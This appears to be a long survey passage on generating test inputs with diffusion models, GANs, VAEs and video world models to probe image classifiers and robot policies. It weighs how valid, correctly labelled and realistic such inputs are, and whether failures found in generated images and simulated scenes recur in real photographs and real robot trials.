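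Rare samples are easier to tell from defective ones in mazes, because anyone can check a route against the walls. *Minority guidance*, which Um and colleagues published in 2024, also steers a diffusion model towards low-density regions. *Local Manifold Approximation and Projection for Manifold-Aware Diffusion Planning* (2025) applied it to a model that plans routes through a maze. The steered model found valid shortcuts that the ordinary one missed, but it also produced impossible routes. Moving each route back towards a local approximation of the valid ones during sampling made impossible routes less common.

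A simpler idea is to raise the sampling temperature by dividing the score function by a number greater than 1. *Boost-and-Skip* (2025), which generates rare samples without guidance, explains why this works badly in diffusion models. The scaled score doesn't correspond to a flattened version of the data distribution at each noise level. Scaling also leads the sampler into regions where the model estimates the score poorly, which can lower image quality.

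All these methods need a reference for what counts as rare. *Beyond Generative Priors* (2026) replaces the generator's distribution with that of JEPA, a separately trained image encoder that serves as a broader model of the world. If a generator learned mostly from studio portraits, street photographs might be rare in its distribution but common in the world. When researchers probe a model, the most useful reference would often be that model's training data, because they want inputs that are rare there.

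### Motion beyond the training range

Kang and colleagues tested whether video generators learn physical laws by training diffusion models from scratch on videos of simulated balls, so they knew exactly what the training data covered. The balls rolled at a constant speed, collided or fell along a curve. Each model received the first three frames of a video, which are enough to work out a ball's speed, and had to generate the rest.

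Training covered speeds from 1 to 4 and radii from 0.7 to 1.5, in the simulator's units. Tests outside these ranges used speeds below 0.8 or from 4.5 to 6, radii from 0.3 to 0.6 or from 1.5 to 2, or both. The error is the average difference between the ball's correct speed and its speed in the generated video. The results for a ball rolling at constant speed include a *floor*, the error that remains when the same program measures speeds in the correct videos.

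| Videos measured | Error inside the training range | Error beyond it |
|---|---|---|
| Correct videos (floor) | 0.010 | 0.010 |
| Medium generator, 3 million training videos | 0.014 | 0.358 |
| Large generator, 3 million training videos | 0.012 | 0.427 |

The large generator was almost as accurate as the measurement allowed inside the training range, but its error was about 36 times larger beyond it. More training data did not reliably help. The medium generator's error beyond the range was 0.433 with 30,000 videos, 0.328 with 300,000 and 0.358 with 3 million. In a test with colliding balls, adding a written description of the starting conditions increased the errors beyond the range.

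The team also left gaps within the range of training speeds. When they trained a generator only on speeds from 1 to 1.25 and from 3.75 to 4, balls that started at a speed in between tended to speed up or slow down towards one of the trained ranges, although nothing pushed them. With a narrower gap, the generator handled most of the missing speeds correctly. Putting some of the missing speeds back also helped, even though the total number of videos stayed at 200,000.

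For collisions, the team left blocks of starting speeds for the two balls out of the training data. Errors stayed small when training examples surrounded the missing block, but were large outside the convex hull of the training speeds. Hull membership was a good guide to error here because the hull covered only the two starting speeds, both of which directly affect the collision. It is a poor guide for images described by thousands of pixels.

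Outside the range of its training data, a generator trained only on fast balls made slow ones speed up. When the team added mirror-image videos to the training data, slow balls sometimes reversed direction, probably because the closest training example was a mirrored one. The team calls this *case-based* generalisation: the generator imitates the nearest example instead of applying a rule. The resulting video can look perfectly smooth, which is a problem for probing. If a generator has no examples of cars braking from very high speed, it may show one stopping in the distance typical of a slower car. The researcher would then be testing the probed model on a much easier situation than intended.

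### Video generators on physics tests in 2026

The generators in those experiments had at most 456 million parameters and were trained on simple shapes. Commercial systems are far larger and produce convincing scenes, but they still make basic errors in motion.

Thozhiyoor, Tripathi and colleagues (2026), in *Principia*, tested six video generators, including Google's Veo 3.1, on scenes with two objects. For example, two blocks of different mass that slide down identical ramps should arrive together. Comparing the objects with each other avoids having to know the camera's scale or frame rate. For most of the laws tested, the score is

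S = 1 − |F₁ − F₂| / (|F₁| + |F₂|)

where F₁ and F₂ are quantities that should be equal, such as the two arrival times. No generator scored above 0.42 overall, although all of them scored around 0.8 on a standard test of visual quality. A pair of objects scoring 0.42 would have one quantity nearly four times the other.

*World Models' Last Exam in Physics* (Gao, Liu and colleagues, October 2026) is a broader test with 40 tasks. Eight generators made 1,280 videos, and software measured quantities such as angles, swing times and water levels. The best model, Seedance 2.5, averaged 57.76 out of 100, and the weakest averaged 18.81.

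Scores differed greatly between tasks. Every generator scored above 93 on a task in which water settles in connected vessels. In the free-fall task, the objects stayed consistent and easy to track in every video but fell at the wrong rate, so the average score was only 26.61. No generator earned any points for physics on a task in which ice containing a stone melts in water.

In a task comparing two pendulums, a 20% error in the measured relationship halves the score, so the best generator's score doesn't mean that it is right 58% of the time. Gao and colleagues also tested the software on 480 simple animations with correct physics. These averaged 97.53, so the generators' low scores probably don't come from faulty formulas. However, the software agreed with a human annotator about which of two videos was more physically correct in only 52% of cases, and two annotators agreed with each other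 in 57%. Small differences in score are therefore weak evidence that one generator is more physically correct than another.

Rankings can also depend on how a test is built. *Physics-IQ Verified* (Rädsch, Asano and colleagues, 2026) audited a benchmark that compares generated videos with recordings of real experiments. About a third of the prompts were unclear, and 30% of the recordings contained irrelevant movement that affected the scores. After the team fixed these faults and changed the scoring, Wan 2.2 fell from first to third among six generators.

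Some newer results look much better. *WorldPhy* (November 2026) tested 13 generators on robot scenes, and Seedance 2.0 scored 6.55 out of 7. A trained model assigned those scores from the videos, without measuring the motion. The scenes also differ from the laboratory tasks, so the generators may actually be better at them. But the *Principia* results show that a video can look good and still get the motion badly wrong, so I would trust scores based on measured motion more for questions about speed, distance or timing.

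Most of these tasks involve ordinary physics, for which the training data should contain plenty of examples. *PhysWeep* (Khanbayov and Kurban, 2026) instead tested three open generators on requests for specific physical values, some common in natural video and some rare, such as gravity as weak as the Moon's. In two of the generators, the videos with motion clear enough to measure showed values that depended on the random seed, which sets the starting noise, and not on the request. One generator produced nearly the same gravity for a given seed whatever value the prompt implied. This happened even for common values, so the problem was not just a failure to extrapolate.

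The scenes were very simple and unlike the generators' training data, which may have worsened the results. Still, a researcher who requests an icy road and draws several samples could mistake differences between seeds for an effect of the ice. Changing the request while keeping the seed fixed would expose this mistake.

Generators do even worse when prompted to show events that break physical laws. *PhyWorldBench* (2025) includes prompts for such impossible events. In results listed by *PhyEvolve* (2026), OpenAI's Sora-Turbo scored 24.6 on basic physics but 3.9 on these prompts, and LTX-Video-2.5 scored 19.4 on basic physics but 1.0 on these prompts. These generators rarely produced events that contradict what they had learned from ordinary video, though stronger systems may do better.

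*The Invisible Hand of Physics* (2026) analyzes the internal states of video generators as they process real videos, and argues that these states encode more physics than the generators' own videos show. That could help developers build better generators, but a model probed this way receives only the finished video.

### Training the generator on broader data

A generator doesn't need to extrapolate if its own training data cover what the probed model's data lack. Waymo relies on this when it uses a general video model to produce driving scenes with elephants. *Test-Time Compositional Generalization in Diffusion Models via Concept Discovery* (2026) points out that large models may already have learned so many basic elements that many apparently new cases are new combinations of them. The experiment with missing speeds supports the approach on a small scale, since wider coverage improved the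 results without adding more videos.

However, broad data in general may not be enough. Kang and colleagues took Stable Video Diffusion, a generator trained on internet video, and trained it further on their rolling balls. Its errors were 0.051 inside the range of training speeds and 0.908 beyond it, both higher than those of the medium generator trained from scratch. They attribute this to the difference between internet videos and their plain scenes. The extra training on a narrow range of speeds may also have overwritten some of what the generator had learned, so the result is weaker evidence about using such a model unchanged.

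Even when the data contain every object in a scene, they may not show how the objects affect one another. Wildlife videos show how elephants walk and road videos show how cars brake, but few videos show an elephant reacting to an approaching car. To make a still image of the two together, a generator only has to combine their appearances, which may be enough to test whether a classifier recognises an elephant on a road. Testing whether a driving agent avoids a collision also requires the right movements, and the falling-object experiment shows how often generators get these wrong for unfamiliar groups of objects.

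Researchers often can't check what a generator was trained on, because developers seldom publish the training data of large models. A convincing video of an unusual event could therefore be a recombination of many similar recordings or an extrapolation from one loosely related example. Kang and colleagues trained their main models from scratch for this reason.

*World Models* (2026), a survey of the field, notes that current generators learn patterns that usually agree with physics but don't enforce physical laws. It suggests combining them with simulation engines, which calculate motion from equations. An engine can work out a car's path at a speed that appears in no recording, and a generator can then make the scene look real. But the engine can only simulate effects that engineers have put into its equations, so it would not reveal a hazard that nobody had thought to model.

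## How often are generated test inputs valid and correctly labelled?

To count a classifier's mistakes, a tester needs to know the right answer for every input. Photographs in an ordinary test set usually have labels that people assigned. A generated image has only the label that the tester intended, and a search that keeps altering the image until the classifier changes its answer may also change what the image shows. Testers therefore have to ask about three separate properties:

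- **Realism** is whether an image looks like a real photograph. A dog with bright green fur looks unrealistic, but anyone can see that it is a dog.
- **Validity** is whether people recognise the image as belonging to the task. Riccio and Tonella call an input valid if a person can confidently give it one of the task's labels. A sharp photograph of a car is realistic but invalid for a classifier of animals.
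- **Label preservation** is whether the image still shows the class it was meant to show. If a tool starts with a handwritten 5 and turns it into a clear 1, the result is valid but has lost its label.

Most test tools report a failure whenever the classifier's output differs from the original label. If a tool changes an image of a 5 into a clear 1 and the classifier labels it "1", the tool reports a failure even though the classification is correct. An invalid image has no correct label, so the classifier cannot mislabel it. A reported failure is therefore evidence of a mistake only if the image is valid and its original label still applies.

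### Five tools and 220 assessors

Riccio and Tonella (2022) compared five tools that generate misclassified images. Two of them, SINVAD and Feature Perturbations, use generative models. SINVAD adds random numbers to the latent vector, and Feature Perturbations alters the output of the generator's first layers. DeepXplore and DLFuzz change the pixels of existing images, and DeepJanus redraws digits as curves and moves the curves' control points.

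Each tool produced 100 misclassified images for MNIST and 100 for SVHN, the collection of house-number photographs, all meant to show a 5. Every tool except DeepJanus also produced 20 ImageNet images meant to show a pizza. Two crowdworkers judged each image, and 220 took part in total. The validity percentages exclude images on which the two disagreed.

Automated checks rated 84% of the images valid and matched human judgements of validity 78% of the time. Both figures are averages across tools with very different faults. The table shows the reported failures of the two tools that use generative models, and its last column is calculated from the published percentages.

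| Tool and data | Reported failures | Raters agreed on validity | Valid | Valid with original label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SINVAD, MNIST | 100 | 96 | 96 | 56 |
| Feature Perturbations, MNIST | 100 | 94 | 93 | 50 |
| SINVAD, house numbers | 100 | 74 | 67 | 6 |
| Feature Perturbations, house numbers | 100 | 75 | 61 | 28 |
| SINVAD, ImageNet | 20 | 10 | 6 | 5 |
| Feature Perturbations, ImageNet | 20 | 20 | 20 | 20 |

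People judged 90% of SINVAD's house-number images valid, but only 9% of the valid ones still showed a 5. Most showed the wrong digit, so only about 6 of SINVAD's 100 reported failures were real mistakes by the classifier.

On ImageNet, both tools used BigGAN, a large image generator, so the gap between them probably comes from how they searched it. Riccio and Tonella point out that Feature Perturbations, unlike SINVAD, keeps the generator's internal values within the range seen in training. That explanation is plausible, but it rests on 20 images per tool from a single class.

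Raters may have misread some of the images that were counted as losing their label. DLFuzz changes pixels only slightly, and on MNIST about 98 of its 100 images kept their label. On house numbers only about 35 did, perhaps because the photographs are small and blurry and often include parts of neighbouring digits. Asking the same people to label unaltered house numbers would show how often they misread them. Misreading alone is unlikely to explain SINVAD's result, because SINVAD preserved a far smaller share of labels than DLFuzz did.

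### What automated checks miss

The two automated validators in the study, DAIV and SelfOracle, both reject images that a VAE reconstructs badly, but they set the cut-off differently. SelfOracle fits a curve to the reconstruction errors on the training images and sets the cut-off so that only a chosen share of ordinary images, here 0.01%, would exceed it. DAIV also accounts for the VAE's uncertainty about each pixel, and picks the cut-off that best separates the training images from an unrelated collection, such as pictures of clothing when the task is to read digits.

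Neither validator worked on the images from generative models. People judged 26 of the images from SINVAD and Feature Perturbations invalid, but both validators accepted all 26. DAIV rejected 11 images from these tools, all of which people had judged valid. The validators probably accepted the invalid images because the generators had learned from the same kind of data as the validators, so even the invalid images were made of features that the VAE could rebuild.

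On ImageNet, both validators accepted all 80 images from the four tools. Riccio and Tonella explain that a VAE trained on such varied photographs learns enough small-scale features to rebuild almost any picture, including pictures people see as a meaningless patchwork. The validators' reported accuracy was 87%, but a program that accepted every image would have scored the same.

Validators can also reject good inputs. DeepJanus generated black-and-white images of house numbers. People agreed on the validity of 76 of these images and judged 46 of them valid. DAIV rejected all 76, and SelfOracle accepted only one, which people had judged invalid. Neither validator checks the label, because a VAE that can rebuild a 5 can usually rebuild a 1.

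*GenOlympiad* (2026) checked whether generated images matched their prompts by asking vision-language models, which take both images and text as input, questions about what the images showed. The models' answers agreed with the majority of human raters on 348 of 365 questions. For 117 questions that required finding specific evidence in the image, agreement was 68% when the model answered directly and 91% when it located the evidence first.

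This agreement with people is much higher than the VAE validators' was, and it covers labels as well as validity. However, the images in that test did not come from a search for classifier errors. The checking model might also misclassify images that the probed model gets wrong, so testers would need to measure agreement again on those failures. *Test Input Validation for Vision-based DL Systems* (2025) instead trains an automated validator on people's judgements of selected images.

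### VAEs, GANs and diffusion models compared

The 2022 study predates the use of diffusion models in such tools. Maryam, Biagiola and colleagues (2024), in *Benchmarking Generative AI Models for Deep Learning Test Input Generation*, put a VAE, a GAN and a diffusion model through the same search. For each task, they made 100 starting images with each generator and kept those that the classifier labelled correctly. A genetic algorithm then mutated and recombined the latent vectors. For each image x, it calculated

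fitness(x) = (confidence in the intended class) − (highest confidence in any other class)

and kept the images with the lowest fitness. The search stopped when the fitness became negative, which means that the classifier preferred another class. The team ran it with a low and a high mutation step, the high one being ten times larger, and 364 people judged the results.

With the high step, these are the shares of reported failures that were both valid and correctly labelled:

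| Data | VAE | GAN | Diffusion model |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 36 of 99 (36%) | 42 of 96 (44%) | 12 of 87 (14%) |
| House numbers | 8 of 66 (12%) | 15 of 83 (18%) | 4 of 95 (4%) |
| CIFAR-10 | 4 of 39 (10%) | 5 of 69 (7%) | 37 of 87 (43%) |
| ImageNet, teddy bear | 9 of 14 (64%) | 23 of 85 (27%) | 46 of 87 (53%) |
| ImageNet, pizza | 15 of 25 (60%) | 44 of 99 (44%) | 63 of 73 (86%) |

The diffusion model was Stable Diffusion 1.5, adapted to each task with a small amount of extra training. It did well on colour photographs of objects and badly on digits, possibly because it was originally trained on colour images. The VAE's high percentages on ImageNet are based on few images, because only 14 of its 100 teddy bear images and 25 of its 100 pizza images were good enough to start a search.

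These shares are low estimates because images count as invalid here if the two people who judged them disagreed about validity. Riccio and Tonella's percentages exclude such images, so the two sets of figures aren't directly comparable. Counting those images as invalid would lower SINVAD's validity on house numbers from 90% to 67%.

Maryam and colleagues found no clear evidence across all the generators that a larger mutation step harms validity or label preservation. But for the diffusion model on house numbers, 15 of 66 failures passed both checks with the low step, compared with 4 of 95 with the high step. For teddy bears, the share rose slightly, from 45% to 53%. Testers would therefore have to check the effect of step size for each task.

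### Results from newer tools

*HyperNet-Adaptation for Diffusion-Based Test Case Generation* (Weissl, Riccio and colleagues, 2026) tests HyNeA, a method that stays closer to the starting image. HyNeA starts with an image from an unmodified diffusion model and attaches a small network to that model. It then trains the added network to make the classifier give a chosen wrong answer, while penalising every change to the pixels.

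People judged that 79% of HyNeA's images still showed the original class, compared with 29% for a tool that searches a StyleGAN and 46% for one that searches Stable Diffusion 1.5. HyNeA's images also looked more realistic, scoring 0.75 on a scale from 0 to 1, against 0.39 and 0.44.

The improvement over the StyleGAN tool is large, but the study was small. Twenty people rated 20 images from each of those two tools and only four from the Stable Diffusion tool. Agreement between raters was only fair (0.34 on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance). The raters also answered an easier question than in the earlier studies. They said whether a named object was present rather than choosing a label, and being given the name may have helped them see the object.

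Merabishvili, Weißl and Stocco (2026), in *Latent Regularization in Generative Test Input Generation*, tried a simpler remedy called *truncation*, which moves a GAN's latent code w towards the average code w̄:

w′ = w̄ + ψ(w − w̄)

Setting the truncation parameter ψ to 1 changes nothing, and smaller values give more typical images. On MNIST, people judged 11 of 25 images valid without truncation and 20 of 25 with ψ = 0.6. On CIFAR-10, the number rose from 13 to 17 of 25, which could easily be chance. A standard measure of the valid images' diversity also fell by 22% on MNIST and 10% on CIFAR-10. Like guidance in diffusion models, truncation can therefore remove the rare inputs that a tester wants.

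Editing an existing photograph is less likely to produce a mislabelled test input than generating a new one. *DILLEMA* (2025) uses language models and a diffusion model to make such edits, and people found that 299 of 300 edited ImageNet photographs had kept their label. Edits were more likely to remove small objects from busy scenes. In edited driving scenes, pedestrians were still present in 11 of the 13 cases on which raters agreed. If an edit removes the pedestrian, a car that detects nobody is correct and should not be counted as failing the test.

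### Why failures mean less when the model is better

The 300 photographs in that check were a random sample of all the edited images. Defects are much more common among the images the classifier got wrong, which are the ones that matter to a tester.

Suppose a generator makes 10,000 images, 2% of which no longer match their labels, and the testing tool counts all 200 of these as failures. If the classifier also gets 5% of the other 9,800 images wrong, it makes 490 genuine mistakes, so 71% of the 690 reported failures are genuine. With the same generator, a much better classifier that gets only 0.2% of those 9,800 images wrong makes about 20 genuine mistakes, so only 9% of the roughly 220 reported failures are genuine.

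In general, if d is the share of defective images and f is the classifier's failure rate on sound ones, the genuine share of reported failures is

(1 − d)f / ((1 − d)f + d)

This assumes that every defective image counts as a failure. If only half did, the shares of genuine failures would be 83% and 16%. Even *DILLEMA*'s rate of one lost label in 300 would leave only about 37% of failures genuine for the better classifier. *DILLEMA* suggests that failures can often be attributed to bugs in the model, but that depends on how often the model fails on sound images.

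An earlier experiment shows the effect. Riccio and Tonella (2020), in *Model-based Exploration of the Frontier of Behaviours for Deep Learning System Testing*, used DeepJanus on pairs of models that did the same job, one well and one badly. For digits, they trained the same network on the same images but gave one version a poor learning rate. People then read 90 misclassified images for each version. DeepJanus searches for failures in the same way, but without a generative model.

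| Probed model | Reported failures checked | Failures judged invalid |
|---|---|---|
| Digit classifier, 99.11% accurate | 90 | 21 (23%) |
| Digit classifier, 84.34% accurate | 90 | 8 (9%) |
| Better lane-keeping system | 142 | 141 (99%) |
| Worse lane-keeping system | 229 | 173 (76%) |

A digit was invalid if the person read it as a different digit from the original, so the digit figures measure whether the label was preserved. For the lane-keeping systems, which steered a simulated car, a road was invalid if its bends were tighter than American road design guidelines allow. The better system left its lane on only one valid road, and that road met the guideline by less than half a foot.

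This makes older validity rates a poor guide for current models. Maryam and colleagues tested classifiers with accuracies from 75% on ImageNet to 99.46% on MNIST. With the same generators and a stronger classifier, the searches would probably have to distort images more to cause an error, so fewer of the reported failures would be genuine. Better generators have the opposite effect because they lower d.

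### Why a good FID does not certify an image

Developers often cite a good FID as evidence that a generator is realistic. To calculate it, they use a standard image-recognition network to turn every image into a list of features. FID then compares the mean features μ and covariances C of the real set (r) and the generated set (g):

FID = ‖μᵣ − μ_g‖² + Tr(Cᵣ + C_g − 2(CᵣC_g)^½)

Here Tr is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. An FID of 0 means that the two sets have the same mean and covariance, which is possible even if no generated image resembles a real one. For example, suppose there is only one feature, and its value is −1 for half of the real images and 1 for the other half. Four generated images with values of −√2, 0, 0 and √2 have the same mean (0) and variance (1), so the FID is 0 even though none of these values occurs in the real set.

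*Precision* and *recall* separate two faults that FID combines. A common method draws a ball around each real image in the feature space, with a radius equal to the distance to its kth nearest real neighbour. Precision is the share of generated images that fall inside at least one of these balls. Recall is the share of real images that fall inside at least one ball drawn the same way around the generated images. A generator that makes the same realistic image of a dog every time can have high precision but will have very low recall.

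Precision is measured for each image, but it only checks whether the image's features resemble those of real images, not whether its label is correct. A clear 1 passes even if the tester wanted a 5. Developers also usually calculate these scores on random samples, and invalid or mislabelled images can be far more common among the failures that a search finds.

FID is still useful for comparing settings. Weissl and colleagues ran HyNeA with several learning rates and found that ranking the resulting sets of images by FID gave a similar order to people's rankings, with a rank correlation of 0.82 (1 would be an identical order). This supports using FID to choose a learning rate, but people still need to check the failures afterwards.

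### Can people tell generated images from real ones?

How often people can spot a generated image depends on what it shows and which model generated it. In *Human Factors in Detecting AI-Generated Portraits*, Kim and Kim (2026) showed 1,664 adults real portraits and portraits generated by ChatGPT-4o and Imagen 3 in July 2025. Participants correctly judged whether a portrait was real or generated 85% of the time on average. People using a computer did slightly better than people using a phone, and accuracy fell with age.

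People did much worse with images typical of the evidence in consumer disputes, such as pictures of damaged cars, spoiled food and receipts. In *Can You Trust What You See?*, Tan, Cinar and Benyekhlef (2026) tested 136 people on such images. Overall accuracy was 64.8%, but for the two strongest generators it was no better than guessing (48.5% for Gemini 3 Pro Image and 51.0% for Flux 2 Max).

Training people to tell generated images from real photographs helps a little, at least with older generators. In *Generative AI Literacy Training Improves Intelligence Analysts' Discrimination* (Kamali, Gerstner and colleagues, 2026), 32 US intelligence analysts were right 72% of the time before a 30-minute lesson and improved by 9 percentage points afterwards. Most of the gain came from recognising real photographs as real.

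These studies measure realism, so they don't show whether an image makes a good test. A person who can tell that a picture of a dented car is generated may still have no trouble labelling it as a car, while some of SINVAD's house numbers look convincing but have the wrong label.

Some models now detect generated portraits better than people do. In *Frontier vision-language models have overtaken young adults at detecting AI-generated portraits*, Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026) gave 19 models nearly the same portraits that human participants saw. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 92.8%, compared with 88.5% for adults in their twenties. Claude Fable 5 identified every generated portrait but also labelled 23% of the real photographs as generated.

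Generated portraits therefore seem to contain traces that many people miss. A model tested on them may also react to these traces, even if everyone who checks the image finds it valid and correctly labelled.

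## Do failures found in generated images and scenes recur in real ones?

The most direct way to check a failure found with generated inputs is to test the model on matching real ones. If a classifier mistakes generated flies on flowers for bees, researchers can collect photographs of real flies on flowers and see whether it makes the same mistake. They also need photographs of flies elsewhere, because the classifier might confuse flies with bees whatever the background.

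Generated and real tests can agree on a model's average score, on the ranking of several models, or on individual failures. A robot might complete seven of ten tasks in both simulation and reality, but fail tasks 1, 2 and 3 in simulation and tasks 8, 9 and 10 in reality. The average scores would match even though no failure recurred. Or three robots might succeed 80%, 60% and 40% of the time in reality but 50%, 30% and 10% in simulation. The simulator would rank them correctly but score each one 30 percentage points too low. A developer could use that ranking to choose a robot, but to repair one they would need to know which simulated failures also occur in reality.

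### Checking with photographs

In *Discovering Bugs in Vision Models using Off-the-shelf Image Generation and Captioning*, Wiles, Albuquerque and Gowal (2022) searched for weaknesses in a ResNet-50 classifier trained on ImageNet. They generated images of a class with Imagen, a Google image generator, and collected those the classifier got wrong. Another model captioned the failures, and Imagen made new images from the captions. When a caption raised the failure rate, they shortened it to find the part responsible.

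The classifier labelled 0.0014% of generated images of flies as bees, but 0.72% when the flies were on flowers. It labelled 0.00047% of generated images of crayfish as chain-link fences, but 1.73% when the crayfish were in nets.

The team then tried images from other sources. With 30 images per prompt from a second generator, DALL·E 2, adding a flower raised the number of flies labelled as bees from zero to nine, and adding a net raised the number of crayfish labelled as fences from zero to four. With 30 photographs per query from Google Image Search, the bee mistakes rose from zero to two and the fence mistakes from zero to four. The photographs are weak evidence on their own. If flowers and nets made no difference, both bee mistakes would still fall among the flower photographs about a quarter of the time, and all four fence mistakes would fall among the net photographs about 6% of the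 time.

A larger check covered 36 more pairs of classes. The team downloaded the first 100 Google image results for each description and tested five ResNet-50s on them. For six pairs, the models made the mistake more often when the description included the suspected cause. Four of those pairs appear below.

| Class and suspected cause | Mistaken for | Plain query | Query with suspected cause |
|---|---|---|---|
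| Robin, flying | Hummingbird | 1.10% | 10.31% |
| African chameleon, orange and white, holding a stick | Agama (another lizard) | 1.70% | 4.35% |
| Lighthouse, on a small island at the horizon | Submarine | 0.38% | 2.68% |
| Lighter, with a flame | Candle | 0.65% | 2.63% |

The other 30 pairs produced none of the expected mistakes with either query. Wiles and colleagues suggest that 100 photographs were too few to reveal them. That is plausible for rare mistakes, since one with a true rate of 1% would be absent from 100 photographs 37% of the time, but unlikely for the most common ones. ResNet-50 labelled 75% of generated white envelopes with a red dot as ping-pong balls, and 42% of generated white, fluffy feather boas as Maltese dogs, yet neither mistake appeared in the downloaded photographs. Either Google returned few pictures that fitted the descriptions, or the mistakes depended on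 how Imagen draws these objects.

Even when the classifier made the same mistake on generated and real images, the failure rates differed widely. It labelled 42% of generated lighters with a flame as candles, compared with under 3% of the photographs. For ordinary images of a class, failure rates were lower on the generated images. ResNet-50 failed on 0.11% of generated Persian cats and 16% of those in the ImageNet test set. For flies the figures were 0.48% and 8%, and for crayfish 0.93% and 18%. The team thinks Imagen's pictures may be more typical of each class than real photographs are.

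### A real failure with the wrong cause

In *Dataset Interfaces*, Vendrow, Jain and colleagues (2023) showed that researchers can easily misread a genuine weakness. They prompted Stable Diffusion for a plate in the grass, and an ImageNet classifier recognised only 2% of the results. Nearly all of the generated plates were empty, while the plates in ImageNet usually have food on them, so the missing food may have caused the failures that seemed to come from the grass.

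To separate the two causes, the team used Textual Inversion, which teaches a generator a new "word" from example images. They taught it a word for "plate" from ImageNet's plates and used that word in their prompts. On the new images, grass reduced the classifier's accuracy from 90% to 75%, while removing the food reduced it to 6%. The team then photographed real plates with and without food, on a table and in grass, and the photos confirmed that the missing food was the main cause.

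When the team searched Bing for plates with utensils, nearly all the plates in the results were also empty, so the search might have supported the wrong explanation. The same problem could affect the Google photographs in the earlier study, because pictures of flying robins may also be blurrier or show smaller birds than other pictures of robins. Kıral and colleagues avoided this problem in their goldfish test by recolouring photographs they already had, so that only the colour changed.

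### Testing robots inside generated video

A robot *policy* is a model that chooses a robot's movements from camera images and an instruction. Real trials require robots and people to reset them, so researchers also test policies inside *world models*, generators that predict what the cameras will show after each movement. The policy chooses a movement, the generator produces the next images, and the policy uses those images to choose its next movement. In these tests, the policy is the probed model.

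Choromanski, Devin and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2025) adapted the video generator Veo 2 to a two-armed robot with four cameras. In *Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator*, they compared eight versions of a policy on five tasks, with 80 combinations of scene and instruction. Each generated episode lasted eight seconds, and people judged whether it succeeded. The study involved more than 1,600 real trials, including those in later experiments.

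The survey *Robotic Video World Models* (2026) lists two measures that such studies use. The *Pearson correlation* shows how closely simulated and real success rates follow a straight line, and equals 1 if they follow a rising line exactly. The *mean maximum rank violation* (MMRV) measures how serious the ranking errors are:

MMRV = (1/n) Σᵢ maxⱼ |Rᵢ − Rⱼ| vᵢⱼ

Here n is the number of policies, Rᵢ is the real success rate of policy i, and vᵢⱼ is 1 if the simulator puts policies i and j in the wrong order and 0 otherwise. Suppose three policies succeed 80%, 60% and 55% of the time in reality and 50%, 20% and 30% in simulation. The simulator swaps the second and third, whose real rates differ by 5 points, so the MMRV is (0 + 0.05 + 0.05) / 3, or about 0.03. The correlation between real and simulated rates is 0.87, although the simulated rates are 25 to 40 points too low.

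Choromanski and colleagues found that their simulator ranked the eight policies accurately on familiar scenes and that simulated and real success rates were strongly correlated. The simulated rates were lower than the real ones, so estimating how often a policy works still requires real trials.

To test unfamiliar scenes, the team edited the first image of an episode to add a coloured cloth, a small or large soft toy, or a new object for the robot to handle, then rebuilt the edited scene on a real table. For the policy that did best on familiar scenes, the simulator correctly predicted that toys would hurt performance least and new objects most. The correlation across these changes was 0.86 and the MMRV was 0.06. This is encouraging, but a high correlation can easily arise by chance with so few kinds of change. In a comparison of five policies, the simulator was more informative about cloths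 and toys than about new objects, partly because every policy did badly with new objects.

The generated videos also showed how the policy failed. When told to put a pink brush in a bowl, it reached for a more familiar banana. When told to quickly grab a red block near a person's hand, it touched the hand. In another scene, it closed a laptop without first moving a pair of scissors out of the way. The team recreated the hand and laptop scenes with props, and the real robot behaved in the same unsafe ways. These confirmed failures are better evidence about particular dangers than a correlation. But they are selected examples, so they don't show what share of the predicted failures would recur on a real robot.

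Other groups have reported similar agreement on success rates. Yang's *WorldGym* found a high correlation with real trials using only the first camera images from real robots. *OSCAR* (2026) reports a significant correlation for seven policies over 65 sessions. But its generator followed the robot actions given for each recorded episode, so the policies didn't have to react to generated images.

The direction of the error varies between simulators. *Persistent Robot World Models* (2026) tested three policies on three tasks and found that both of its generators made the tasks easier than they were in reality, the opposite of Veo's error. It used only five real trials for each policy and task, so the real scores are uncertain. Reducing the number of sampling steps to save time could also change which policy appears best. *Video World Models Need Predictable Latents* (2026) ran three policies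 on 17 tasks inside five generators and found that, with only two sampling steps, only some of the generators kept the real ranking of the policies.

### Matching scores, different failures

*GigaWorld-1* (2026) proposes that a simulator should preserve a policy's risks as well as its success rate and ranking, but its main measure is a correlation of success rates. In *WorldFailBench*, Zhang, Tang and colleagues (2026) tested whether such correlations also indicate agreement on failures. They ran five policies on 20 tasks in seven generators and in RoboTwin, a conventional physics simulator used as the reference.

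The team divided each task into stages, such as reaching, grasping and placing, and experts recorded the stage at which each failed episode went wrong. For every stage, the team calculated each policy's failure rate and correlated these rates with those from RoboTwin. They also ran RoboTwin a second time to measure how closely its results matched between runs.

| Where the policies ran | Correlation of success rates | Correlation of failure stages |
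|---|---|---|
| RoboTwin, second run | 0.942 | 0.903 |
| DW05 | 0.597 | 0.052 |
| GE-Sim 2.0 | 0.260 | −0.004 |
| Ctrl-World | 0.173 | 0.095 |
| A2World | 0.043 | −0.061 |
| BWM | 0.039 | 0.045 |
| Cosmos-Predict-2.5 | −0.083 | −0.046 |
| DreamDojo | −0.307 | −0.123 |

DW05 was easily the best generator for comparing success rates, but the team could learn almost nothing from it about where different policies failed. The second RoboTwin run had high correlations on both measures, so random variation explains little of the gap. In a task of arranging blocks by size, one policy failed while grasping the smallest block in 66% of RoboTwin episodes. In DreamDojo, the same policy failed at that step in 6% of episodes and at the placing stage in 46%, so a developer who relied on DreamDojo would have worked on placing instead of grasping.

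The success-rate correlations are also much lower than expected from the Veo results. The two studies used different generators and calculated the correlations differently. Zhang and colleagues compared the policies within each task and averaged the correlations, while the Veo study compared overall success rates, which lets errors on different tasks cancel out.

They also compared six of the generators with a real humanoid robot, the G1, using four policies for each of two tasks. A2World's correlation for failure stages was 0.47 when the robot swept up rubbish but only 0.05 when it collected clothes. The team did not repeat the real trials, so it is unclear how high a correlation even a perfect simulator could have reached.

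### What Waymo describes and what others have measured

Waymo's engineers can control its driving generator by changing the car's route, rearranging the road layout and other traffic, or describing a change such as snow in words. They can also take a recorded drive in which the car yielded and simulate what would have happened if it had gone ahead. Waymo says that its generator stays realistic when the new route departs from the recorded one, whereas methods that only reconstruct the recorded scene break down. The company also says that simulations converted from dashcam videos are the most realistic because they start from real footage.

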